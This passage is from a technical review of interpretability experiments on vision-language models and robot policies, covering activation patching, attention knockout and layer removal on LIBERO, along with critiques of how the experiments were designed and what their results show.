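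Linear probes and the logit lens could still read information after the point where restoring the visual tokens stopped helping. The text group includes the question, the role tokens and the final position, so these results show when information leaves the visual tokens but not which text tokens receive it. The test also used multiple-choice questions, which can favour the route through the question. In open-ended recognition, Salazar and colleagues could change the answer by patching visual tokens throughout most of the network.

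In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) argues that an answer that can be read from the middle of the backbone may have no effect on the output. In 68–91% of three models' errors on the yes-or-no questions in POPE, the logit lens showed the correct answer in the middle layers. Replacing activations in those layers almost never corrected the errors.

This result is much less informative than it appears because of how the experiment was designed. For example, when the correct answer was "yes" but the model said "no", the replacement activations came from a question that the model had correctly answered "no". Adding those activations would be unlikely to produce a "yes", whether or not the middle layers affect the answer.

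It is also doubtful that the readable signal reflects visual evidence. When the models wrongly said "no", their middle layers favoured "yes" in 95–100% of cases. When they wrongly said "yes", the middle layers favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. Layers that leaned toward "yes" for every photograph would produce the same pattern.

### Choosing between sight and memory

Most of the patching experiments above change the image and keep the question fixed. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, did the reverse. They showed five VLMs everyday objects in the wrong colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. The models often gave the pictured colour in both cases, and their accuracy was only 18–56% when asked for the usual colour.

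For the causal tests, the researchers kept the cases in which a model answered both questions correctly. They patched activations at the final position from the vision run into the memory run, and vice versa, and measured the effect on the difference between the logits of the two colours. Most of the effect built up over a window of 7 to 16 layers in the second half of the backbone.

Patching individual heads showed that 2.5–4.8% of them had unusually large effects. Switching off the heads that promoted the answer from the run they were copied from changed 68–96% of the remembered answers to the visible colour, but altered only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about what was visible. Some late heads wrote the answer directly, while earlier ones changed which information the model used. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the earlier heads shifted attention between image and text. In PaliGemma, attention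 to the image hardly changed, but the heads extracted different information from it.

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small group of heads to answer from memory. Part of this asymmetry may come from how they found the heads, since they compared two questions about the same picture. When they instead selected heads by changing the picture, switching those heads off changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the visual answers, so visual answers also depend on particular heads in at least some models. The experiments covered only the final position, so they could have missed earlier steps.

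The result extends beyond colour. On a second set of odd images, such as a snowplow clearing sand, switching off the corresponding heads changed 38–59% of answers from memory and 4–14% of answers based on the image. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

### Why the locations differ

| Study | What changed | Task | Main location |
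|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | words in the question | recalling facts about something pictured | MLP layers 1–4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | attention routes | questions about objects and relations | question tokens in lower and middle layers, then the final position |
| Kim and colleagues | groups of attention heads | naming the main object | middle and late heads, role tokens and final position |
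| Bhutani and colleagues | image quality | multiple-choice questions | information leaves visual tokens 31–55% of the way through the backbone |
| Lietzow and colleagues | question, with the same image | reporting a visible or remembered colour | heads in the second half, measured at the final position |

All five studies include a LLaVA model, so differences between model families cannot be the main reason the reported locations differ. Many of these locations are compatible, since a model could interpret "this building" in early layers, move image information to text positions in middle layers, and choose between vision and memory in later ones.

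The evidence is strongest for the effect of the task. When Salazar and colleagues applied the same patching test to the same model, the main route changed between recognition and spatial relations. Chameleon and the range of depths in Bhutani and colleagues' results show that architecture also matters. In Gemma 4, restoring visual tokens stopped helping about four layers later for one set of questions than for another.

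The choice of corruption can produce a false location, as the comparison between noise and matched photographs in BLIP shows, but the effect is not always so large. In Bhutani and colleagues' main experiment, switching between blur, pixel noise and low light, each adjusted to aim for a 15-point drop in accuracy, shifted the result by at most 1.4 layers within any one model. None of the three changed what the picture showed, so the result does not establish that degraded images and matched pairs are interchangeable.

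### From an answer to an action

Finding the Approve button resembles locating an object in a photograph, and on a cluttered screen the model may well gather the button's position at the instruction's tokens. But an agent also has to choose Approve over Decline. Patching between two screenshots with the buttons swapped would show how information about the layout reaches the click, even if the instruction were "Approve" both times. Finding where the agent makes that choice requires changing the instruction, as with the red and blue blocks. Lietzow and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, but it contrasts a visible colour with a remembered one, whereas both buttons are visible.

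Most of these studies also score a single answer token, but a click may take several tokens, and many robot models output continuous movements. Salazar and colleagues found the same preferred routes after the model had written part of its answer, which suggests their results could extend to somewhat longer outputs. Wulff and Cangelosi adapt patching to robots by measuring the error in the predicted movement instead of an answer's probability.

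Reasoning before an action can also make the decision harder to locate. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, studied questions that combine several visual judgments. The answer often became readable from the activations before the model finished reasoning. Stopping at that point cut the number of reasoning tokens by 79.1% on one benchmark and 74.5% on another, while average accuracy rose by about three percentage points. If a computer-use agent reasons in the same way, it may choose a button well before it writes the first coordinate, and patching it at that coordinate could miss the choice.

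An action also changes what the model receives next. A patch that moves a robot's gripper two centimetres to the left may not affect the outcome if the next camera image lets the robot correct itself, but the same movement could ruin the task if it knocks over a block.

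## Removing instructions, attention paths and layers from robot policies

Most experiments on robot policies remove the instruction, particular attention paths or whole stacks of layers, then count how many tasks the robot still completes. Success rate is a strict measure, since one bad movement can ruin an attempt, but it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If the scene alone is enough to determine the task, a robot can succeed without its instruction, and the parts of the network that process the instruction will look unnecessary.

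### The four LIBERO suites

Nearly all of these experiments use the same simulated benchmark, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). It has 130 table-top tasks for studying how robots learn one skill after another, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The simulator counts an attempt as a success when a logical condition holds, such as the bowl being on the plate. In the original paper, policies learned no better from descriptive instructions than from task numbers alone, an early sign that the benchmark requires little language understanding.

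Later studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks. Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and one without. The gap between their success rates (in per cent) shows how much each suite depends on language.

| Suite | What differs between its ten tasks | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | which of two identical bowls to put on a plate | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | which object to pick up | 98.8 | 99.6 |
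| Goal | only the goal; objects and layout stay the same | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| Long (LIBERO-10) | longer tasks, typically with two steps | 92.0 | 86.0 |

A policy that picked one of the ten Goal tasks at random and carried it out perfectly would score 10%. In the other suites the scene usually identifies the task. Each Object task, for example, has its own set of distractor objects around the target.

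Policies trained with instructions can also succeed without them. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), $\pi_{0.5}$ received images but no instruction, and succeeded in 68.2% of Spatial episodes, 56.6% of Object, 71.6% of Long and 10.2% of Goal. These figures are a useful baseline for how $\pi_{0.5}$ performs when it can move normally but has no stated goal.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a more direct test, which gave OpenVLA-OFT an instruction from a different task. The experiment checked the final scene against every task's success condition to distinguish a robot that carried out the wrong task from one that failed to complete any. The policy followed the new instruction on the Goal suite, but on the Spatial suite, where the layout predicts the task, it acted as if the instruction had not changed. Claims that a policy "ignores language" should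 therefore specify the suite on which it was tested.

### Changing the scene and the instruction

LIBERO's test scenes differ from the training demonstrations only by slight shifts in where the objects start. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected that policies were repeating memorised movements, so they tested this in *LIBERO-PRO* by changing the objects, positions, instructions, goals and surroundings. Success collapsed for OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ once the target had moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, and for $\pi_{0.5}$ at about 0.4. In the Goal suite, with objects in new positions, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 38% of episodes and the other two in none.

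Some of the failures look very much like memorisation. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot reached for the empty spot where it normally stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot still picked up the dressing. But the salad dressing task belongs to the Object suite, where the scene alone is enough to identify the task, so the result with the nonsense instruction is weak evidence of how the same policy would behave in the Goal suite.

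In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks using seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% on the standard tasks to 69.6% on the variants, $\pi_0$'s from 94.2% to 53.6%, and OpenVLA's from 76.5% to 15.6%. Changing the arm's starting pose lowered success the most for the two stronger models, to 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 6.0% for $\pi_0$.

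Rewording the instruction did less harm than most of the other changes, which the researchers attribute to policies ignoring the instruction. They found that a blank instruction hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite. When they replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction, with both on the table, success fell close to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original target. These tests have the same weakness as the nonsense instruction test.

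Newer policies do much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% success across all 10,030 variants for ABot-M0, which had no extra training on them and scores 96.8% on standard LIBERO. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy, 2.1 points above $\pi_{0.5}$, and 96.2% on the variants with a new starting pose. Fei and colleagues raised OpenVLA-OFT's success with a moved camera to 92.8% by fine-tuning it on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, so the early collapses were partly due to training data and were not a fixed limit of the architecture.

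Another way to change the input is to cover part of the image. Shi and colleagues painted over the target object in the background colour, which lowered success by an average of 76 points in $\pi_{0.5}$, 60 in OpenVLA-OFT and 48 in OpenVLA. Painting over the whole robot lowered success by 69 points in OpenVLA and 56 in $\pi_{0.5}$, but only 18 in OpenVLA-OFT, probably because OpenVLA-OFT receives measurements of the robot's pose as a separate input. The other two, as tested, had to get this information from the image.

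None of these experiments can show where in the network a fault occurs. When a robot reaches for an object's old position, its vision encoder may still have encoded the new position correctly.

### Cutting attention in $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA

Shi and colleagues used attention knockout, blocking chosen attention paths at every layer, and ran 200 episodes per suite. In the table, "action → text" means that action positions could not attend to text positions, and "image ↔ text" means that image and text positions could not attend to each other. Success rates are in per cent.

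| Model | Blocked attention | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | none | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| | action → text | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 39.0 |
| | action → image | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | image ↔ text | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| | image ↔ text and action → text | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 |
| | image ↔ text and action → image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
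| OpenVLA | none | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| | action → text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | action → image | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 1.0 |
| | text → image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Goal column gives the clearest evidence that $\pi_{0.5}$'s visual tokens carry information from the instruction. All ten tasks share one scene, so a policy needs that information to reach 96.5%. With action → text blocked, it can come only through the visual tokens.

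Blocking image ↔ text closes this route and gives a score of 11.5%, close to the 10.2% that $\pi_{0.5}$ scored with no instruction. The robot still completes most Spatial and Object tasks, so it can still move competently, but it no longer receives a usable goal.

However, the direct route from text to action evidently carries some information. On Object, with image ↔ text already blocked, blocking the direct route as well lowers success from 71.5% to 46.0%. On Goal, doing so makes almost no difference.

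Shi and colleagues conclude that a visual-to-action path dominates $\pi_{0.5}$ and limits the role of language. The first claim fits the data, but the second doesn't follow. Blocking action → image attention removes both the picture and the instruction information that the image positions have absorbed, so the resulting 4.0% doesn't show how much each contributed. On the Goal suite, language determines which task the robot performs, and it reaches the action mostly through the image positions.

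In OpenVLA, the image tokens come before the instruction, so they cannot carry information from it. Blocking attention from the action tokens to the text therefore removes the robot's access to the goal, and success is zero on every suite. Losing only the goal should leave success at about 10% on the Goal suite and much higher on suites where the scene reveals the task, so the text positions must supply more than the goal.

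Some of the information that the text positions supply is probably visual. OpenVLA still completed 44% of Spatial tasks when the action positions could not attend to the image. To do so, it needed some information about the scene, which could have come only through the text positions. When the text positions could not attend to the image, success was zero.

OpenVLA wraps each instruction in a fixed question, "What action should the robot take to…?", and the experiment blocked the question and the instruction together, so the words that name the task may not be what matters most. In the only separate test, on the newline, average success fell only from 70.5% to 70.1%. Blocking only the instruction's own words would show more about how OpenVLA uses language.

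The researchers also compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same examples. Activations changed most at the text positions in $\pi_{0.5}$ and at the image positions in OpenVLA. Fine-tuning may have reshaped $\pi_{0.5}$'s text vectors so that information about a goal could pass from them to the visual tokens, but a change in arrangement does not show what information the model uses.

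### Why two cuts can do less harm than one

On the Long suite, blocking image ↔ text attention in $\pi_{0.5}$ reduced success from 93.5% to zero. Strangely, blocking action → text attention as well brought it back to 71.5%.

The second cut does not restore the path from the instruction to the action. $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 71.6% on this suite with no instruction, so the policy with both cuts probably behaves as if it received only images. Its scores on Spatial and Goal are also within three points of the no-instruction figures, but its score on Object is about ten points lower.

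With only the first cut, the action positions still attend to text vectors that the backbone computed without access to the image. Such vectors did not occur in $\pi_{0.5}$'s training, and they may cause errors in its movements. The second cut removes them. This would explain why success recovers, but not why the same vectors are so much less harmful on Spatial and Object. Errors have more time to build up in longer tasks, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a drop to zero.

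Some of the drop in success on Long also comes from blocking text positions that contain no words. $\pi_{0.5}$'s text input begins with a start marker and ends with a newline, and groups of positions in the model send roughly 28–45% of their attention to the start marker. Blocking the action positions from attending to these two tokens lowered success to 57.5%, while blocking them from attending to the instruction's words lowered it only to 86.0%. So most of the fall to 39.0% under the full action → text cut has little to do with the instruction.

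But the start marker can't be the whole explanation either. With both cuts, the action positions have no access to it, yet the robot still does better (71.5%) than with only action → text blocked (39.0%). These two conditions differ only in whether image and text could interact beforehand. On this suite, visual tokens that contain information from the text lead to worse actions when the action positions can't access the text itself. The experiments do not explain why.

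If one cut can undo the damage from another, the size of a drop in performance cannot measure how much information a path normally carries. Shi and colleagues describe their method as a test of necessity and leave activation patching to future work. Patching would supply plausible text vectors instead of leaving them out.

### How deep the image matters

Shi and colleagues also blocked paths over a few layers at a time. In $\pi_{0.5}$, blocking action → image around the most sensitive layer lowered success on Long to 4.0%, while blocking action → text made little difference at any depth. The link between action and image was strongest at layer 14 of 18 (counting from 0). In OpenVLA, there were several regions where blocking lowered success to zero. The late bottleneck in $\pi_{0.5}$ shows where the action expert depends on the visual tokens, but those tokens may have gained information about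 the goal in much earlier layers.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before Acting*, removed visual tokens at different depths in OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and their own model, QwenVLA-OFT. They took 1,500 recorded robot trajectories and used an object detector to mark the arm, the target and the area between them. At one backbone layer at a time, they set some or all of the visual tokens in those regions to zero, let the remaining layers run, and compared the predicted movement with the recorded one. In all three models, removing the tokens in early layers greatly increased the error, but removing every marked token in the deepest layers hardly changed it.

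The researchers take this to mean that deep layers underuse visual evidence. To correct it, they fed features from a second vision encoder into the deep layers, and their policy beat earlier methods by 9.0% in simulation and 7.5% on real robots. However, the same pattern would appear if the visual information had already moved to the text or action positions before the deep layers. Bhutani and colleagues found a similar shift in question-answering models, where the information left the visual tokens partway through the backbone. The improvement doesn't show which explanation is right, because the second encoder also adds 0.8 billion parameters and takes in a higher-resolution image.

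This result is in some tension with the late bottleneck in $\pi_{0.5}$, but the two experiments measure different things. Zeroing a token at layer 16 leaves intact the information that other positions took from it in earlier layers, including layer 14. The scores also differ, because Luo and colleagues measured the error of single predictions on recorded images. An error that is small by that measure could still make a gripper miss its object when the robot acts on its own predictions.

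### Removing layers and retraining

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Drop-Then-Recovery*, removed whole transformer blocks, fine-tuned what remained on LIBERO and measured success again. Where a block is missing, the residual stream passes through unchanged. To compare parts of the network, they either removed every second block or kept only the first and last. OpenVLA-OFT's action module is a small MLP without such blocks, so they narrowed its hidden layers to a half or a sixteenth of their width. The table shows the average success rate across the four suites, in per cent.

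| Model | Reduced part | Half removed | Extreme reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (95.0 intact) | vision encoder | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| | language backbone | 98.3 | 95.1 |
| | action module | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ (91.7 intact) | vision encoder | 80.8 | 62.4 |
| | language backbone | 93.3 | 91.0 |
| | action expert | 93.2 | 26.2 |

OpenVLA-OFT matched the full model with only two of its 32 language blocks. The paper describes the vision and action parts as much less tolerant of removal than the language backbone. This holds for the vision encoder in every comparison, but $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert lost half its blocks without harm and failed only in the extreme case.

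For a more careful choice of blocks, the researchers imagined a dial $\alpha_i$ on the output $F_i$ of each block, set to 1 in the intact model and 0 when the block is gone. A block's importance is how strongly the action loss $\mathcal L$ responds to a small turn of the dial:

$$I_i=\mathbb E\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i=1}=\mathbb E\left|\left\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_i},\,F_i\right\rangle\right|$$

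where $h_i$ is the residual stream after block $i$. With only two of $\pi_{0.5}$'s 18 language blocks left, this score selected blocks 0 and 5, and the policy recovered to 92.2%. With the last two blocks instead, it reached 81.9%. It is tempting to conclude that the important computation happens early. But an early block has learned to process vectors that have just entered the backbone, and the last two have not, so they start retraining at a disadvantage.

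Without retraining, removing 4 of the 32 blocks from a fully trained OpenVLA-OFT lowered success on Goal from 98% to 78%, and removing 8 lowered it to 18%. Removing only the MLPs from 4 blocks lowered it to zero. But a version that had 16 blocks removed before fine-tuning succeeded in all 50 test episodes, so the original policy was using blocks that a retrained one doesn't need.

Recovery after removal and retraining shows that a smaller network, starting from the remaining weights, can learn the tasks. It doesn't show where the original network selected its goal, because fine-tuning can move that computation to the blocks that remain. A failure to recover would be even weaker evidence, because the training might have been too short.

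Training length also affects the most striking result, the rise from 95.0% to 98.3%. Each version was tested on 800 episodes, so chance in the testing is unlikely to explain the rise. But OpenVLA-OFT's developers reported 97.1% for the full model, and Fei and colleagues list 97.6% for a version that, like Sun and colleagues', was trained on all four suites together. Sun and colleagues' full model had probably not reached its best within the fixed number of training steps. The smaller one may have learned faster, which is a practical advantage but not evidence that the extra layers reduced performance.

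Removing a block also removes different parts of the two architectures. In $\pi_{0.5}$, removing a language block leaves the parts that produce its keys and values, about a quarter of the block's parameters, because the action expert needs them for attention. The expert also keeps all 18 of its own layers, so it could learn to combine image and instruction itself. OpenVLA-OFT gives cleaner evidence because only the small MLP follows its backbone, which means the two remaining blocks have to do all the mixing of image, instruction and action. The policy still succeeds in 95.4% of Goal episodes.

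This is less surprising given what the Goal suite requires. A policy has to tell apart ten fixed sentences, which takes $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits, and link each one to a movement it has practised in the same scene. It never has to interpret a new sentence. An easy benchmark therefore explains the standard LIBERO results better than a useless backbone does, and Sun and colleagues call for tests with more complex language.

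Results under harder conditions support this. On LIBERO-Plus, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success fell from 81.4% to 77.6% with half the language blocks and to 68.8% with only two blocks. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, removing half the blocks lowered success by 0.6 points on the easy tasks and 6.6 on the hard ones. A real arm also sorted soft parcels, with 60 grasps per model in each of two layouts. In the first layout, the full model succeeded 38 times, the half-size backbone 39 times and the two-block version 33 times. These differences are too small to mean much, and parcel sorting depends little on the instruction.

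The largest loss on LIBERO-Plus came when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. Success fell from 60.3% to 49.7% with half the blocks and to 36.1% with two. The language backbone processes visual tokens as well as words, so its extra layers may help the policy adapt a movement to an unusual situation. Success fell less with reworded instructions, from 70.9% to 65.8% with half the blocks and to 61.0% with two, but those instructions still asked for tasks that the robot had already practised.

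## Substituting activations and instructions in robot policies

Blocking or removing part of a policy shows whether the robot can do its task without it. Researchers can learn more by substituting activations from a different task or naming a different object in the instruction. Where the arm then goes can show whether the replacement carried a goal, a location or a complete movement.

Grant and colleagues did this on the largest scale, with more than 420,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task). They studied five VLAs: $\pi_{0.5}$, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA, a flow-matching model with 0.9 billion parameters.

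### Empty and altered instructions

The simplest substitution in the study replaces the correct instruction with an empty one. The table gives success rates on LIBERO, in per cent, for both instructions. A dash means the study reports no comparison.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 91.0 → 31.6 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 86.4 → 56.6 | 92.6 → 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 → 96.0 | 92.0 → 58.0 | – | 98.0 → 12.0 |
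| X-VLA | 100.0 → 60.0 | 98.0 → 48.0 | 87.6 → 28.0 | 94.0 → 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 → 70.0 | – | 83.0 → 67.0 | 97.0 → 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 → 0.0 | – | – | – |

All four models tested on the Goal suite again scored lowest there. Unlike the other models, SmolVLA failed all 500 Object episodes, even though the target can be identified from each scene alone. But a version of SmolVLA trained on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, succeeded in 82.0% of easy episodes without an instruction, compared with 85.0% with one. The dependence on language therefore comes at least partly from training.

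In an earlier workshop version of the study, Grant and colleagues reported that empty prompts made no significant difference to success, and concluded that vision "completely dominates" language. The newer figures don't support that conclusion.

An empty instruction is also an unusual input, so a policy may fail for that reason rather than because it lacks a goal. Naming a different object in the scene is a cleaner test. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in the Object suite in *Encoded but Not in Control*. $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the newly named object in 13.0% of trials and for the original target in 86.5%. GR00T N1.7 went for the original target in 96.5%. On real robots, the two models went for the original target in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials, respectively.

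These policies do respond to language, though. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal suite. Replacing only the nouns with random ones lowered it much less, to 96.6% on Object and 81.5% on Goal. The remaining verbs and prepositions may be enough to distinguish many of the ten Goal instructions.

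Linear probes could recover the newly named object from the policies' activations, which Jiang and colleagues present as a gap between encoding an instruction and acting on it. The probe result is unsurprising, since the name is part of the input. Their test of the action modules is more informative. They applied the final action readout to earlier layers, and naming another visible object changed the resulting predictions more than naming an absent one did. So the new name does affect how the policies compute the movement, but usually not enough to send the arm to a different object.

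### One task's activations in another task's scene

Suppose researchers have recorded a robot's activations as it turned on the stove (the source task), and the robot is now about to put a bowl on a plate (the destination task). In their main experiment on $\pi_{0.5}$, Grant and colleagues overwrote the activations at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert with the recorded ones at every pass through the network.

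To score an episode, they compared the robot's movements $a_{\text{inj}}$ with those of ordinary runs of the two tasks:

$$\Delta=\cos(a_{\text{inj}},a_{\text{source}})-\cos(a_{\text{inj}},a_{\text{destination}})$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of movements have the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. An episode is source-like if $\Delta$ is above 0.05, destination-like if it is below −0.05, and a tie otherwise. The main override rate is the share of non-tied episodes that are source-like. For example, 39 source-like episodes, 1 destination-like episode and 60 ties would give a rate of 39/40, or 97.5%. The alternative rate includes ties and is the share of all episodes with $\Delta$ above zero.

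| Model | Episodes | Override rate | With ties included | Success at destination task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The tie-inclusive figures for X-VLA and GR00T are based on the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded actions, and cover somewhat fewer episodes. SmolVLA's scoring has no tie category. For X-VLA, the study also gives a tie-inclusive rate of 39.5% based on commanded actions, so fewer than four in ten episodes can have clearly followed the source task, despite the headline figure of 99.8%. The $\pi_{0.5}$ result is the only one that hardly depends on how the researchers treat ties.

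A large disturbance might push a policy into some familiar movement regardless of what the disturbance contains. To check this, Grant and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size into $\pi_{0.5}$. Of 200 episodes, 45.5% were closer to the source task, about what chance would give. Without injection, the rate in related tests was between 0% and 5.6%. A rate near 50% can therefore mean only that the robot has stopped doing its own task. This makes SmolVLA's overall 52.1% weak evidence of redirection, while $\pi_{0.5}$'s 99.6% must depend on the content of the recorded activations.

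The team repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, using a $\pi_{0.5}$ policy fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven table-top tasks. When the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl, injecting activations from a block-stacking run made the arm go for the blocks in all 26 trials. With the two tasks swapped, the arm performed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials and reached for the toy but failed to grasp it in the other eight. Injecting random vectors produced the source task once in 48 trials, and runs without injection never did.

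The researchers then moved the source object 10–15 cm from its recorded place. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded coordinates and closed its gripper on nothing. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Grant and colleagues conclude that the expert contains motor programs bound to fixed coordinates in the workspace, and that this explains why fine-tuned policies fail when objects move.

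### A replay of the recorded movement

This conclusion doesn't follow from the injection, which takes place in the expert's last two layers, 16 and 17. Only a readout follows layer 17, so when the researchers overwrite that layer's output at every action position, nothing from the current image or instruction can affect the readout. Overwriting layer 16 as well makes no difference, since layer 17's own output is discarded.

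The flow-matching equations show what the robot then does. Let $\epsilon$ be the starting noise and $v_k$ the direction that the expert predicts at step $k$. In the recorded run and the injected run, the directions are the same and only the noise differs:

$$a_{\text{source}}=\epsilon_{\text{source}}+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}v_k,\qquad a_{\text{inj}}=\epsilon_{\text{new}}+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}v_k$$

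Subtracting one from the other gives

$$a_{\text{inj}}=a_{\text{source}}+(\epsilon_{\text{new}}-\epsilon_{\text{source}})$$

Grant and colleagues derive this result themselves and confirm it in simulation. With the source run's noise, the injected model reproduced the source action exactly. With fresh noise, the error was 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, while the action itself had a length of 1.03. The physical trials reused the source noise, so the arm was in effect playing back recorded commands. The simulated trials used fresh noise, but the extra term has no consistent direction, so the movements still tended toward the source task over a whole episode.

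A policy that tracked every object perfectly would give the same result. If its commands for picking up a block were replayed after the block had moved, the arm would close where the block used to be. In the UR10e trials, the arm went to the displaced object when nothing was injected, which is evidence against fixed coordinates in the policy itself. The evidence for memorised coordinates comes instead from ordinary rollouts, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, in which policies without injection reached for places where objects no longer stood.

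For the same reason, the 99.6% is almost no evidence of where in the network $\pi_{0.5}$ selected its goal. By the last layer, the recorded vectors reflect every earlier choice, wherever the network made it. The same may apply to OpenVLA-OFT, where the injections replaced a layer's full output. If they replaced it at every position, the remaining layers received only recorded activations, whichever layer the researchers picked.

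Some of the other controls help interpret the score, though they don't help establish location. When the researchers shuffled the order of the recorded steps, 87.0% of episodes still counted as source-like, so a high override rate does not require the arm to follow the source path. In a stricter comparison of whole paths that allows for differences in speed, 87.0% of episodes were closer to the source overall, but only 45.8% of the 24 episodes in the Long suite were.

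Weaker injections come closer to a real test because they leave the live activations some influence. When recorded and live activations were blended equally, 34 of 35 episodes were source-like. When recorded activations made up a quarter of the blend, only 4 were, and the robot completed its own task in 19. The movement thus shifts gradually with the strength of the injection. But a blend in the last two layers mixes two nearly finished movements, so it doesn't show where each goal came from.

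### Separating the object from its location

A more useful experiment would inject activations early enough for the network to combine them with the current scene, and would use pairs of runs in which the requested object and its location vary separately. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* does both, in $\pi_{0.5}$ and two other models with action experts, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2.

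In the example with the two coloured blocks, the run that receives the patch has the red block on the left and the blue block on the right. The instruction asks for the red one, so the arm goes left. The activations come from one of three other runs. The last three columns give the direction the arm should take if the patch carries the requested colour, the target's location or the layout of the scene.

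| Source of the activations | Colour | Location | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blocks swapped, "blue" requested (arm goes left) | right | left | right |
| B: same scene, "blue" requested (arm goes right) | right | right | left |
| C: blocks swapped, "red" requested (arm goes right) | left | right | right |

Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern across the three comparisons. Grant and colleagues' injection could not produce the "colour" pattern, because the recorded movement does not depend on the new scene.

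The study measures how far the patch moves the predicted path $\tau$ toward the path for the other object in the original scene:

$$E=\frac{\langle \tau_{\text{patch}}-\tau_{\text{original}},\ \tau_{\text{other}}-\tau_{\text{original}}\rangle}{\|\tau_{\text{other}}-\tau_{\text{original}}\|^2}$$

If the two paths differ by 20 cm in one direction and the patch shifts the original path by 14 cm in that direction, $E$ is 0.7. The researchers used 13 pairs of household objects and tested each pair of runs in both directions with eight noise samples. They kept the noise the same with and without the patch, which removes the extra term that affected the simulated injections.

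In the early backbone layers, patches at the noun produced the colour pattern. For example, when the banana was on the left in the original scene and on the right in the new one, patching in the original activations for "banana" sent the arm to the right. The patch transferred the choice of object, and later layers determined where that object was. Patches at early image positions produced the layout pattern. Deeper in the backbone, patches at the text positions produced the location pattern, even in comparison C, where both runs used the same words.

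The team also replaced only what the action expert receives from the backbone. Doing this at three neighbouring layers moved the path about 70% of the way to the other object in $\pi_{0.5}$ and MolmoBot, and just over 40% in MolmoAct2. In comparison A, where both targets have the same location, the effect never exceeded 0.022. Patching only the image, noun or text positions at those layers also had little effect in A, so the expert is unlikely to receive the object and the layout separately and combine them itself. The backbone evidently computes the target's location before the expert uses it.

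$\pi_{0.5}$ stores some of this location information in its visual tokens. In comparison B, the two images are identical, yet patching the image positions in the middle layers redirected the arm. Shi and colleagues' attention knockouts support the same conclusion. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the image positions cannot attend to the instruction that follows them, so the same patch had exactly zero effect.

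These patches cover only the first moment of each episode, with two possible locations. They can't distinguish a stored coordinate from the start of a movement plan, or show where the model makes later choices such as when to close the gripper. They also required a policy that moves differently when the instruction names a different object, and in many of Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO trials the policy did not. If a policy has learned one target per scene, changing the named object may have little effect.

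A preliminary patching test in *STAGE* (2026) illustrates this difficulty. It moved activations at layer 16 of OpenVLA between the two prompts in each of 100 pairs, where the prompts named different targets. The patch brought the decoded action closer to the one for the other target in 37% of cases. But swapping the instruction also changed the actions very little by the paper's measure (0.080, compared with 0.070 for the patch), so there was little effect to transfer.

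### Evidence for a split between goal and movement

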